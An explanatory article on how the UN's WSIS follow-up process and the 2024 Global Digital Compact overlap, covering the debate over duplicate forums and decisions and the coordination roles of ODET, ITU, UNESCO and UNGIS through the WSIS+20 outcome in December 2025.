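# WSIS+20 and the Global Digital Compact: the debate over alignment and duplication

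## The two UN agreements and how each is followed up

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) and the Global Digital Compact are two United Nations agreements on digital technology. Governments reached the first at a two-part summit, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, when just over 15 per cent of the world's people used the internet. They adopted the second in New York in September 2024. The two share much of their subject matter, including internet access, digital skills, human rights online and internet governance. The Compact did not replace WSIS, and each agreement has its own arrangements for checking progress. From late 2024, governments and UN agencies argued over whether the UN would do the same work twice, and whether it should carry out the Compact through the processes it already had for WSIS.

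### What governments agreed in 2003 and 2005

The UN had planned the summit in two phases. The Geneva meeting, on 10–12 December 2003, produced a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action, but delegates did not settle how to finance digital technology in developing countries or who should govern the internet. The Tunis meeting, on 16–18 November 2005, added the Tunis Commitment and the Tunis Agenda. According to a later account by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, delegates took up both questions again in the Tunis Agenda. All four texts appear in ITU's *WSIS outcome documents Geneva 2003* (2005).

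WSIS participants shared the aim of building a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" information society. The summit's *Plan of Action* (2003) set ten indicative targets towards that aim for 2015, including connecting schools and universities and bringing information technology within reach of more than half the world's inhabitants.

The Plan's more lasting contribution was its eleven action lines, numbered C1 to C11. Each is a theme of work with a list of suggested steps, and the themes range from infrastructure and security to media and ethics. C7, on applications, has eight branches, including e-health and e-agriculture, so some accounts count eighteen lines. In an annex to the Tunis Agenda, the governments at WSIS named the UN agencies, called facilitators, that might look after each line.

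C2, for example, covers information and communication infrastructure. The Plan lists twelve steps under it, most of them for governments, including attracting investment in networks, connecting public institutions such as schools and post offices, and building regional internet exchange points to cut the cost of carrying traffic. ITU is the facilitator. According to ITU's *Action Line C2*, it held its first open meeting on the subject in Doha in March 2006 and its sixteenth, a one-hour online session, in April 2021. Anyone with an interest in WSIS could attend.

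An action line is a looser arrangement than the name suggests. It has a responsible agency and a regular meeting, but it puts no legal duty on any government. It also brought no new money, because the Tunis Agenda told agencies to work within existing resources, and the Agenda ruled out new operational bodies for the follow-up. *The World Summit on the Information Society*, a retrospective from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, describes the lines as areas for policy discussion. It is by the lead author of the UN's own 20-year review report. The same author notes that many governments, especially in the Global South, have found the lines useful for organising national policy. That helps explain why few wanted to give them up in 2025.

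### The bodies that follow WSIS up

Two of these bodies are places for discussion. The WSIS Forum is an annual meeting that ITU runs with UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD). Governments, companies and civil society groups use it to compare projects and share methods. Most of the facilitators' meetings on C2 have taken place there.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) grew out of a dispute over internet governance that the Geneva summit had not resolved. In the Tunis Agenda, governments asked the Secretary-General to convene the forum by mid-2006 and gave it twelve tasks. It discusses public policy for the internet, identifies emerging issues and may, "where appropriate", make recommendations. It has no oversight function, and its conclusions are not binding. Its influence depends on who attends and who follows up on the discussions at home. More than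 170 national, regional and youth forums have formed around it.

The other two are intergovernmental. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), one of the UN's principal organs, oversees WSIS follow-up across the UN system. Its subsidiary body, the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), does the detailed work of reviewing progress and drafting resolutions for ECOSOC to adopt. The Secretary-General's report on WSIS goes first to the CSTD, then to ECOSOC. The United Nations Group on the Information Society (UNGIS) coordinates the work among UN agencies.

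The General Assembly oversees all of this and reviewed WSIS in 2015 and 2025. The second review, WSIS+20, ended on 17 December 2025 with resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). Governments kept nearly all of the structure. They reaffirmed the action lines, asked for the WSIS Forum to continue every year and made the IGF a permanent UN forum. They also set the reporting cycle at two years and scheduled the next full review for 2035.

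### The Compact

In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states promised to improve digital cooperation. A year later, the Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda* proposed the Compact, which would set out shared principles for an "open, free and secure digital future for all". According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the negotiations, the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden led the talks from October 2022, and Zambia took Rwanda's place a year later.

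The plans for following up the Compact changed over time. In a policy brief of May 2023, the Secretary-General suggested a new annual Digital Cooperation Forum, partly to reduce duplication among existing forums. The first negotiating draft, of April 2024, relied much more on existing processes. The UN would build on WSIS processes to carry out the Compact, and the WSIS+20 review would consider adapting the action lines to fit it. However, the draft also proposed a new office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate digital work.

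The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reported that more than ten states broke the silence procedure before the Compact was adopted. Under this procedure, a text passes unless a state objects before a deadline. On 22 September 2024, the day of adoption, Russia and five co-sponsors tried and failed to add a paragraph against UN intervention in domestic affairs to the Pact for the Future, the larger document to which the Compact is an annex. The UN General Assembly then adopted both without a vote as *The Pact for the Future* (2024), resolution 79/1.

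The Compact has five objectives:

1. Close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.
2. Widen access to the digital economy and its benefits.
3. Foster a digital space that is open, safe and respectful of human rights.
4. Advance fair and workable approaches to governing data.
5. Strengthen international governance of artificial intelligence.

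Most of the content of the Compact's first three objectives is familiar from the WSIS action lines. The last two cover topics that WSIS barely addressed, and governments created new bodies for them: a scientific panel on AI, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a working group on data governance under the CSTD.

Like the WSIS texts, the Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS & GDC*, a guide for civil society groups, lists both under "discussions", a category separate from processes with legally binding outcomes. Governments and other non-UN actors lead about 80 per cent of the Compact's commitments and actions, according to the UN's *GDC Implementation Map* (2025). Because neither agreement is enforceable, reports and reviews are the main way to hold anyone to them, so a dispute over who writes the reports matters more.

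### How the Compact is followed up

Governments restated their commitment to the WSIS outcomes in the Compact, so there was never a formal question of one agreement cancelling the other. They also added three follow-up provisions for the Compact itself.

In paragraph 71 of the Global Digital Compact, member states asked the Secretary-General for an implementation map showing what the UN system and others were doing to meet each commitment. They wanted the map's contents included in the Secretary-General's regular WSIS report before the WSIS+20 review. According to *Follow-up and review action 9*, an entry in the UN's public progress tracker, the task was due by 30 September 2025 and is complete.

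They also called for a coordinating office in the Secretariat. This became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which supports the Compact's follow-up and works alongside an inter-agency Working Group on Digital Technologies (WGDT).

The third provision is a high-level review by the General Assembly during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Secretary-General will write a progress report for it, and the CSTD, the IGF and the action line facilitators will contribute. WSIS bodies will therefore supply evidence for the Compact's review but will not run it.

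| | WSIS | The Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Founding texts | Geneva 2003 and Tunis 2005 | Resolution 79/1, annex I (2024) |
| Division of the work | Eleven action lines | Five objectives |
| Coordination among UN agencies | UNGIS | WGDT, with ODET |
| Reporting | Secretary-General's report every two years, through the CSTD | Implementation Map (2025), then a progress report for the review |
| General Assembly review | 2015, 2025, next in 2035 | 2027 |

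### Two calendars

The timing made the overlap harder to manage. The General Assembly set the date of the WSIS review in 2015, years before anyone proposed a Compact. The Compact was then adopted fifteen months before the review ended, so the UN was putting the new agreement into practice while governments were still deciding the future of the older one.

The IGF illustrates the difficulty. Its mandate was due to expire in 2025, but UN staff still had to plan the Compact's first three years. Their draft Implementation Map of 31 July 2025 named the IGF and the WSIS Forum as channels for the second year's work, although the Assembly did not confirm the future of either until December. The risk was small, since hardly anyone expected governments to close the IGF, but the plan relied on bodies whose terms were still being negotiated.

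People involved in WSIS noticed the problem early. ITU was already briefing its member states on the Compact in February 2025, in *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents* (2025). In July the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs held a session in Geneva on aligning the Compact with the review. It did so because participants had asked for one, according to a notice republished by DotAsia, the body behind the .asia internet domain.

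Under the April 2024 draft of the Compact, the Assembly would have reviewed it every two years, starting in its eightieth session. The Assembly concluded WSIS+20 in that session, so governments could have examined both agreements within the same twelve months. They instead settled on a single review of the Compact two sessions later.

One advantage of this sequence was that governments negotiating the WSIS+20 resolution already had the Compact's final text and could write links to it into the older process. For example, they asked the action line facilitators to connect each line to the relevant Compact commitments and to report to the CSTD in 2027. They had less room to link the Compact's process to WSIS, because the Compact's review was already fixed. They only encouraged the review meeting to consider how well the two agreements were fitting together.

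How far it will do so was still undecided in late 2026. Under the UN's *Follow-up and review action 13*, the President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors between September 2026 and September 2027 to lead talks on how the review will work. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argued that this procedural choice about the review's scope could decide much of the UN's future role in technology, and that almost nobody was watching it. Schoemaker works at the UN's own university, which is some reason to discount the claim about the UN's role, though the claim about inattention is easier to believe.

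### Timeline, September 2024 to November 2026

- **22 September 2024:** The General Assembly adopts the Compact.
- **December 2024:** UNGIS completes a table matching the Compact's commitments to the action lines.
- **27 March 2025:** The General Assembly settles the procedure for the WSIS+20 review.
- **April 2025:** The CSTD issues its 20-year review report on WSIS.
- **June 2025:** The IGF meets in Norway.
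- **July 2025:** The WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event takes place in Geneva. At the end of the month the UN has a draft of the Compact's Implementation Map.
- **30 September 2025:** Deadline for publishing the Implementation Map.
- **17 December 2025:** The General Assembly concludes WSIS+20 with resolution 80/173 and asks UNGIS for a joint road map covering both agreements.
- **April 2026:** UNGIS presents the joint road map to the CSTD.
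- **30 June 2026:** Target date for starting to collect data for the Secretary-General's report on the Compact.
- **September 2026:** The General Assembly's eighty-first session opens, and with it the period for preparing the Compact's review.
- **October 2026:** The ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis become co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due in New York on 3–4 May, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

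## What duplication meant, and how far the two processes overlap

Almost everyone who spoke about WSIS and the Compact between 2023 and 2025 opposed duplication. They agreed so easily partly because the word covered three different complaints. Some meant that both agreements dealt with the same subjects, such as internet access. Others meant that the UN would run two forums of the same kind for much the same audience. A third group worried that governments would decide the same question twice, perhaps with different answers.

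Covering the same subject in both agreements adds little expense by itself, since one agency can often do the work for both. But a second forum requires more money and travel, and a second decision can undo an earlier one.

In paragraph 106 of resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly took a narrow view of duplication, seeking to avoid "wasteful duplication of resources and decision-making processes". That wording does not mention shared subjects, and "wasteful" leaves room for overlap that somebody finds useful. But the Assembly dropped the adjective in paragraph 120, and again in paragraph 122, where it requested the joint road map. Governments can therefore quote paragraph 120 to support merging the two processes or paragraph 106 to support keeping them apart.

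### The argument for using WSIS machinery

Supporters of carrying out the Compact through WSIS argue that the two cover the same subjects, the existing bodies work, new bodies cost money, and small delegations cannot attend every meeting. Speakers presented much of this argument on 7 July 2025 at "Bridging Visions", a session in Geneva held by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA).

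According to UN DESA's outcome document, *Bridging Visions* (2025), the session produced a "clear reaffirmation" that WSIS mechanisms were fit for carrying out the Compact. That claim carries somewhat less weight because the eight speakers in UN DESA's transcript, not counting the moderator, all came from governments, the European Commission or UN bodies, and several helped to run WSIS. The moderator, Thomas Schneider, closed by saying that everybody was willing to align and that the "how" was probably trickier.

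The Compact and the WSIS action lines cover the same subjects. Cynthia Lesufi of South Africa, who chaired ITU's council working group on WSIS, argued that matching the Compact's priorities to the action lines would turn principles into measurable action without a separate, possibly conflicting framework. The outcome document also recommends keeping the action lines "technology neutral". Under that approach, AI does not need its own action line because the existing one on ethics already applies to it.

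David Souter, lead author of the UN's 20-year review report, disagreed in part. Writing for APC in November 2026, Souter said that the Compact took up issues that WSIS had not fully discussed, especially AI and data management, and that WSIS was no longer the single reference point it had once seemed. Souter also advised on the WSIS+20 consultations and regards the original summit as a turning point, so this is not the view of a WSIS opponent. ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, had already conceded at "Bridging Visions" that the Compact went further than WSIS on AI and data governance. The premise is sound for connectivity and skills but much weaker for AI and data.

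As evidence that the existing bodies work, Lamanauskas cited about 15,000 entries in the WSIS database of projects and 50,000 people who had taken part in the WSIS Forums. Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official, had earlier compared the WSIS bodies to a Swiss Army knife at an IGF workshop in December 2024, recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #143 From WSIS to GDC* (2024). If a blade is blunt, he argued, you sharpen it instead of buying another knife and then wondering which to use.

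But these figures measure activity, and a busy forum can still have little effect on policy. At the same workshop, Amrita Choudhury, a former member of the IGF's advisory group, asked who was reading the IGF's reports and whether they reached the governments that needed them. David Fairchild, a Canadian diplomat in Geneva, said the Compact existed because some states felt that WSIS was missing certain areas. He still thought the existing system could handle them. The dispute was therefore partly about whether WSIS bodies could do the work and partly about whether they had been doing it.

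One argument against duplication was that new bodies cost money. In 2025 it drew on UN80, the Secretary-General's programme to make the UN more efficient. Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya, one of the two ambassadors leading the WSIS+20 talks, told the July session that the review was taking place while the UN was under pressure to improve efficiency and remove duplication. Tawfik Jelassi of UNESCO reported that member states had told UN agencies to get their act together.

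Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, also cited UN80, but to support stronger coordination across the UN system, which was the job of Gill's own new office. The same budget pressure could therefore be used to argue against new bodies or for a new coordinator. None of the speakers estimated what a parallel process would cost. Existing bodies also cost money, and in resolution 80/173 governments called for a stronger IGF secretariat and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for the forum.

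**Small delegations cannot attend everything.** This is probably the best of the four. Altukhova, of the SDG Lab, said more than 20 UN bodies and forums already deal with digital cooperation. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and non-profits, told the IGF workshop that civil society groups and participants from the global majority struggle to follow, travel to and take part in several processes at once. Small diplomatic missions have the same difficulty.

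Merging forums would not remove the whole burden, because a two-person mission may find one meeting with a very long agenda no easier than two short ones. Location matters too. In August 2023 the FOC Advisory Network's *FOC-AN Proactive Advice*, written for a coalition of governments that promotes internet freedom, warned that delegates in New York tend to be generalists and that the UN there is less open to outside groups. Some groups wanted more than access to meetings. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* welcomed the Compact as a chance to renew cooperation after the technological changes since WSIS, provided that it rejected the "equal footing" model of participation. Members of that coalition therefore had little reason to want the Compact to follow the WSIS model unchanged.

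### What the tables of matches show

UNGIS, the inter-agency group for WSIS, drew up a matrix to test how far the subjects overlapped. ITU circulated a draft to its member states in February 2025 as *WSIS Process and 2030 Agenda*. Its four columns list the text of each Compact commitment, the related Sustainable Development Goals, the related action lines, and the existing WSIS structures and activities. The working group responsible for the Compact then based the UN Implementation Map on the matrix, adding milestones for commitments that the UN leads or supports.

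The method works best for paragraph 11(a) of the Compact, in which governments promised to develop targets and indicators for "universal meaningful and affordable connectivity". UNGIS matched this promise to Goal 9, on infrastructure and innovation, and to nine of the eighteen action lines, including C2 on infrastructure. The existing activities include ITU's data hub and the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, which compiles digital statistics.

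In the annex to the Map, the UN set a milestone for the Partnership to develop one set of indicators by the third quarter of 2025 to monitor both the action lines and the Compact's commitments. Five months later, in the WSIS+20 resolution, governments asked the same Partnership to review existing indicators and report to the CSTD in 2027. This overlap is useful because one group of statisticians can serve both agreements, and a second group would be wasteful.

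Even this row has some padding. It lists a guide to e-agriculture strategy and a strategy on digital health security, neither of which seems likely to do much for connectivity indicators.

The two processes overlap less on AI governance. Paragraph 55 of the Compact sets out general aims, such as promoting scientific understanding of AI, and UNGIS matched it to every action line. Paragraph 56 contains the practical commitments, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, and UNGIS matched it to only three lines: C2, C5 on confidence and security, and C10 on ethics.

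| Compact commitment | Action lines in the UNGIS matrix | Action lines in the Implementation Map |
|---|---|---|
| 11(a): connectivity indicators | Nine of eighteen | The same nine |
| 48: working group on data governance | Apparently none | All |
| 55: general aims for AI governance | All | All |
| 56: AI panel and Global Dialogue | C2, C5, C10 | C2, C5, C10 |

The data governance row changed the most. Its cell for action lines appears to be blank in the draft matrix, but by July 2025 UN staff had filled it with "all". Probably nobody had a good answer and "all" was easier to defend than a blank cell, since the subject itself is unlikely to have changed so much in a few months.

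A table like this can show that an agency already works on a related subject, so governments know whom to ask before they create something new. A blank or thin row is also informative. But the table has no column for how closely the existing work matches or whether it is any good. UN staff also pasted the same list of WSIS structures into most rows of the Map, so the WSIS Prizes, an award scheme for digital projects, appear among the initiatives relevant to founding a scientific panel on AI.

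The compilers also had a stake in the answer. UNGIS consists of the agencies that carry out WSIS, with ITU as secretariat, so a table full of matches supported their case for keeping the work. This doesn't make the entries wrong, but specific matches, like the one for 11(a), deserve more trust than those that cover all eighteen lines.

### Three possible cases of a duplicate forum

The Digital Cooperation Forum came closest to outright duplication. In a 2023 UN policy brief, the Secretary-General gave the IGF and WSIS an important role in supporting the Compact, but argued that separate efforts would not be enough. He wrote that without a transparent framework for implementation, "duplication of efforts will persist".

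The replies were mostly hostile. In June 2023 Global Partners Digital's *Food for thought* noted that nobody had fully explained how the Compact would fit with WSIS. The FOC Advisory Network could not tell whether the new forum would replace the IGF and, if so, why the UN needed a replacement. The IGF's own leadership panel and advisory group, though hardly neutral, offered a practical alternative. Their letter to the ambassadors running the negotiations, published by the IGF, described the IGF as "best-suited" to host reviews of the Compact.

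Some of the opposition had little to do with duplication. The brief's "tripartite" format included governments, business and civil society, but did not treat the technical community, the engineers and organisations that keep the internet running, as a separate group. ARIN's *The Global Digital Compact* (2023), a protest by the heads of three such organisations, quoted Gill as placing technical experts within civil society. The three heads would presumably have objected to that even if the IGF had never existed.

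The critics also had to deal with a gap that the Secretary-General had correctly identified: no existing forum had the job of following up on the Compact, which did not yet exist. CircleID's *A Digital Protocol From Kyoto and Cyber Message From Hamburg* (2023) quoted a statement that the Compact "should not duplicate existing forums and processes", but the statement also acknowledged a need for regular review and follow-up. Giving that job to an existing forum would still cost less than giving it to a new one, and governments left the proposed Digital Cooperation Forum out of the final text. When the moderator of the 2024 workshop asked whether the IGF should take over the unused name, Cancio replied that the IGF had been a digital cooperation forum for years.

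Governments put a new working group on data governance inside an existing body, the CSTD. Under paragraph 48 of the Compact, the group's possible topics include principles for governing data, ways to make national data systems work together, and the flow of data across borders. Governments encouraged it to report to the General Assembly by the eighty-first session, which ends in September 2027.

At "Bridging Visions", Gill called the Compact's new processes on AI and data "necessary additionalities" and said the UN was dealing with data governance for the first time. The second claim may be fair for talks among governments, but it is too strong for the UN as a whole, since the Implementation Map also lists a data governance group under the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO run, and a separate UNESCO initiative. Duplication here is more likely among UN agencies, and it would exist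 whichever agreement the CSTD group belonged to. At WSIS+20, governments noted the group's establishment and did not start another.

The AI bodies are outside the WSIS structure, and whether the panel duplicates WSIS work is a separate question from whether the Dialogue does. The panel's task is to assess evidence on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. None of the main WSIS bodies does that, so it is difficult to call the panel a duplicate of any of them.

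Whether the Global Dialogue duplicates existing work is harder to judge. It brings governments and other participants together to discuss policy, much as the IGF does, and the IGF already had a policy network on AI. ITU's AI for Good summit also had its own governance dialogue, which appears among the Map's milestones. Fairchild argued in 2024 that the IGF could take in every new digital issue under its existing mandate, but acknowledged that some states thought it should keep to internet governance. Gill answered in July 2025 that complex problems such as AI need stronger engagement from governments, which the new channels were meant to provide. Governments limited the extra cost by scheduling the Dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, which helps with travel, but delegations still need someone who can follow the subject.

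### Deciding the same question twice

Duplicate decisions got less attention than duplicate forums, but there is a clear example of them. In the Compact, governments recognised the IGF as the "primary" multi-stakeholder platform for discussing internet governance. According to Fairchild, weeks after the Compact's adoption the G77, a bloc of developing countries, forced a General Assembly vote that removed "primary" from a resolution on technology for development. Fairchild read the vote as one small sign of a wider effort to weaken the IGF. In December 2025 governments put the word back in paragraph 96 of the WSIS+20 resolution, which was the third decision on it in fifteen months.

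Gill had this kind of reversal in mind at "Bridging Visions", and hoped that governments would not use WSIS+20 to negotiate down what they had agreed in the Compact. On AI and data, they mostly avoided this by deciding very little; they "note" the Compact's approaches to both and propose no alternatives. Paragraph 85 of the resolution, on training and resources for AI, repeats paragraphs 60 and 61 of the Compact word for word. This duplication does no harm, because the two promises cannot conflict.

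The next paragraph has more practical effect. In it, governments asked the UN's inter-agency working group on AI to consult the action line facilitators, map the UN's existing AI training and report to the Global Dialogue in 2026. WSIS agencies would therefore contribute to a forum outside WSIS. The request also included a fellowship for government officials. But the mapping overlapped with work that, according to the Implementation Map, the same group had already begun: an online catalogue of UN training on AI, due by the end of 2025.

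## Who coordinates: ODET, ITU and UNESCO

ITU and UNESCO co-chair the inter-agency group that took on the task of mapping AI training. They can ask other agencies what courses they run and suggest who might fill a gap, but they cannot order anyone to drop a course, because each agency takes its instructions from its own member states.

In 2025 people often used "coordination" to cover implementation and oversight as well. An agency implements a programme when it commits its own staff and money, as ITU does with its digital skills courses. Governments oversee that work when they examine the results and change the agency's instructions if they are dissatisfied. They do this for WSIS as a whole in the General Assembly, ECOSOC and the CSTD, and for each agency in its governing body. Coordination is weaker than either, because officials from different agencies compare plans and try to avoid overlap,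 but nobody has to agree.

ODET mainly coordinates, while ITU and UNESCO both coordinate and run programmes. None of them oversees anything on behalf of governments, so "leading" on digital matters mostly means calling the meetings and writing the first draft.

### Three mandates

ODET grew out of Gill's office as the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to propose an office that would build on the Envoy's existing activities and resources, and to set out its staffing and funding. According to the Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, the General Assembly approved the proposal in December 2024. Gill moved to the new office in the New York Secretariat the following month.

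In *Implementation of the Global Digital Compact and WSIS Process*, Gill (2025) described ODET's work to the CSTD that April. ODET was helping member states to follow up the Compact, co-chairing the WGDT, and designing an online version of the Implementation Map with UNCTAD and the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO. The online map would show projects by governments, companies and others as well as by UN agencies. ODET does not lead any WSIS action line.

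ITU's role in WSIS is much larger. ITU's *Action Plan for Implementing the Global Digital Compact* (2025) lists it as the only lead agency for C2, on infrastructure, and C5, on confidence and security. ITU also leads C4, on skills, and C6, on laws and regulation, with several partners. It hosts the WSIS Forum, keeps the database of projects, and provides the secretariat of UNGIS. In the WSIS+20 resolution, governments invited ITU, as that secretariat, to set up a task force on finance for digital development in poorer countries. They offered no new money for the task force, which should bring recommendations to the CSTD in 2027.

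UNESCO leads C3, on access to information, and is the only lead agency for C10, on ethics. The Tunis Agenda also lists it for culture and media. Its claim to a role in AI rests mainly on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021. Cedric Wachholz of UNESCO called this the only global normative instrument on the subject, according to the transcript in ITU's *WSIS+20 meeting* (2025). UNESCO has also worked with the UN's communications department to build coalitions around global principles for information integrity, and has updated its internet "universality" indicators to include themes from the Compact.

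The mandates overlap less than the rivalry might suggest, and only in coordination, where there are now two groups. ITU and UNESCO lead different action lines, agencies such as UN DESA and the World Health Organization lead others, and ODET runs nothing like C2 or C10.

### UNGIS and the WGDT

In the Tunis Agenda, governments asked the Secretary-General to create UNGIS within the Chief Executives Board (CEB), where the heads of UN agencies meet under the Secretary-General. UNGIS began work in 2006. The WGDT first met on 21 October 2024, a month after governments adopted the Compact. It belongs to a steering committee for the whole Pact for the Future, and the Secretary-General chairs that committee too.

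ODET and ITU co-chair the WGDT, though some accounts name only one of them. ITU wrote in January 2025 that it shared the role with ODET, and Gill later told the CSTD that his co-chair was ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin.

Figures for membership are less reliable. Gill counted 35 agencies in the WGDT in April 2025. An ITU official said UNGIS had 50 that November. At the same meeting, UNESCO put the membership of the AI working group at over 40 and ITU put it at over 50, so these numbers are probably rough. ITU's *Highlights and Outcomes* (2026) records that more than 40 UN entities attended a high-level UNGIS meeting in July 2026.

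| | UNGIS | WGDT |
|---|---|---|
| Began work | 2006 | October 2024 |
| Parent body | CEB, under the Tunis Agenda | Steering committee for the Pact for the Future |
| Chair | Rotates: UNESCO (January 2025), UNCTAD (to July 2026), ITU (2026–27) | ODET and ITU jointly |
| Members | About 50 (ITU, November 2025) | 35 (Gill, April 2025) |
| Main product for the Compact | UNGIS matrix, then the joint road map | Implementation Map |

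Several agencies, including ITU, have senior seats in both UNGIS and the WGDT. In January 2025, UNESCO, ITU, the UN Development Programme, UNCTAD and one of the UN's regional commissions led UNGIS. Gill's list of the WGDT's chairs and vice-chairs includes the first four and a regional commission, as well as ODET, the UN human rights office, UNIDO, UN DESA and the UN University.

Many of the same agencies lead the WGDT and UNGIS, so neither group is likely to produce a plan that the other doesn't expect. The WGDT built its Map on the UNGIS matrix, which it might not have done without these ties. ITU's role in both groups reduces the rivalry in this way. But the overlap is also good evidence of redundancy, since an agency in both groups must prepare for two sets of meetings about much the same work.

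The WGDT and UNGIS still report to different bodies. ODET co-chairs the WGDT, which reports through a committee that the Secretary-General set up for the Pact. UNGIS has a chair from one of the agencies and a secretariat provided by ITU, and its road map goes to the CSTD. This difference seems to be why both groups exist, and a shared co-chair cannot change it. ITU is now in a rather strong position. Since July 2026 it has both chaired UNGIS and provided its secretariat, and if the 2025 arrangement still holds, it also co-chairs the WGDT.

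### What each body asked for

ITU made its claim early. In the January 2025 plan it wrote that the Compact's objectives, principles and commitments were "directly aligned" with its existing mandates, and it went through all five objectives to show how. The case is strong for connectivity, where ITU has the statistics, the regulators' meetings and a school-connection project with UNICEF. On AI, ITU pointed to more than 100 technical standards, with 150 more in preparation, and offered its AI for Good summit as a platform for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. (The first Dialogue did take place in Geneva in July 2026, in the same week as AI for Good.)

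The claim looks weak on data governance, where ITU's evidence is largely statistical indices, work on making data systems compatible, and a working group it shares with UNESCO. ITU also assessed its own work, and an agency's work can be "aligned" with an objective that the agency is unable to deliver.

On 17 November 2025 Suela Janina of Albania, one of the two ambassadors leading the WSIS+20 talks, met the members of UNGIS in Geneva and asked where they wanted the draft resolution to emphasise their role. The members share an interest in the group's survival, but most of them spoke for their own subjects, which is fairly typical of an inter-agency group. The human rights office wanted stronger language on surveillance, the postal union wanted services for people who are offline, and the World Health Organization wanted to add sentences on health. UNCTAD, which then chaired the group, promised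 a joint statement from the chair and vice-chairs later that day.

ITU made the fullest case for UNGIS itself. Its speaker said that WSIS had adapted first to the Millennium Development Goals, then to the Sustainable Development Goals, and was now taking in the Compact. The speaker also cited ECOSOC resolution 2025/18, which recommended strengthening UNGIS in paragraph 132. CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* (2025) reports that the CSTD drafted the resolution in April and ECOSOC adopted it on 29 July. The resolution gave ITU stronger support than its own opinion, although the delegates who draft texts in the CSTD are those who already follow WSIS.

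UNESCO wanted its subjects recognized more than it wanted any particular coordinator. In its *WSIS+20 Outcome document Zero Draft Text inputs* (2025), a marked-up copy of the first full draft, it pressed to replace "information society" with "information and knowledge societies" and to add more on media and information literacy. In November Wachholz asked again for a reference to the ethics Recommendation. On coordination, Wachholz supported bringing the Compact's commitments into the work of the action lines and offered to help clarify who does what.

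ODET was friendlier to UNGIS than one might expect. Its *Written Input to the Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* called the plan to strengthen and enlarge UNGIS "timely and welcome". ODET proposed that the Secretary-General establish the group within the CEB, with a permanent secretariat paid for from existing resources. The Tunis Agenda had already placed UNGIS there, so the request suggests that the link had weakened. The proposal would also have brought UNGIS closer to the Secretary-General and, presumably, made ITU's hold on the secretariat less secure.

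ODET was much less open to WSIS bodies supervising the Compact. Besides objecting to the joint road map, it asked governments to delete two paragraphs that would have extended the oversight of ECOSOC and the CSTD to the Compact. ODET called this arrangement a "peculiar inversion" that would put a political agreement made at the highest level under a technical one made by ministers.

This ranking is hard to defend, because WSIS was a summit, the General Assembly reviews it, and ODET noted in the same document that the Assembly had endorsed the Tunis Agenda. ODET had a better argument in its comments on the road map, where it pointed out that several of the Compact's tasks belong to UN bodies accountable to someone outside the WSIS structure. The CSTD could ask those bodies for a report but would have little power over them.

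### A contest between New York and Geneva?

The Internet Governance Project read this as a struggle for influence. Shortly before the IGF met in Norway in June 2025, it argued that ODET saw WSIS as competition, while agencies in Geneva and Paris feared losing control of "digital" to New York. It said ITU, UNESCO and the CSTD had joined forces and lobbied governments to insist on integrating the two processes. This demand left open which process would absorb the other. The group predicted that bureaucratic inertia would keep both running in parallel.

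Much of this rests on unnamed "long-time observers", and there is some public evidence against it. ODET and ITU were running the WGDT together at the time. Gill sat on the IGF's leadership panel and spoke to the CSTD of the "important complementarity" between the two agreements. According to ITU's *Report on the United Nations General Assembly's Overall Review* (2026), the Secretary-General's representative, Guy Ryder, told the General Assembly in December that WSIS provided an implementation architecture. That is close to what the Geneva agencies had been saying all year, and the Secretariat would have had little reason to say it if it hoped to replace them.

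Polite statements are weak evidence, since officials rarely attack a sister agency in public. ODET's phrase "peculiar inversion" and its wish to see UNGIS under the CEB are harder to dismiss. The reading is probably right that both sides cared about who would be in charge, but it is less convincing about motive. Governments had given ODET a mandate to follow up the Compact, so it would have had reason to defend the Compact's separate standing even if nobody's budget or prestige had been at stake.

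### From the Zero Draft to the final text

The wording on ODET became less favourable during the negotiations. In the copy of the Zero Draft that UNESCO marked up, governments "welcome" the establishment of the office and describe it as strengthening coordination across the UN system. CADE's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* noted that the first revision, of 7 November, described the office as doing this together with existing mechanisms. In paragraph 109 of the adopted resolution, governments only "note" the office. UN diplomats choose between these verbs carefully, because "welcome" implies approval while "note" is neutral.

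ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* reproduces paragraph 121, in which governments call for UNGIS to continue its work as the UN system's "inter-agency mechanism for advancing policy coherence and programme coordination on digital matters". ODET had put almost the same words, with "stewardship" before "mechanism", into its own proposal, and they also appear in UNESCO's copy. The two sides therefore did not disagree about the description, and the phrase was not a defeat for ODET.

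They disagreed about who would control UNGIS, and the changes on this point went against ODET. In the text UNESCO returned in October, governments would have asked the Secretary-General to strengthen UNGIS and to consider adding ODET, by name, as a member. In mid-November Janina still seemed to be describing an invitation to the Secretary-General. UN General Assembly papers show a fourth revision on 13 December, four days before adoption. In the final text, governments invited UNGIS to reform itself and admit "further United Nations entities", without naming any. They also specified that ITU would provide the secretariat and that the chair would rotate every year, and they did not place UNGIS under the CEB.

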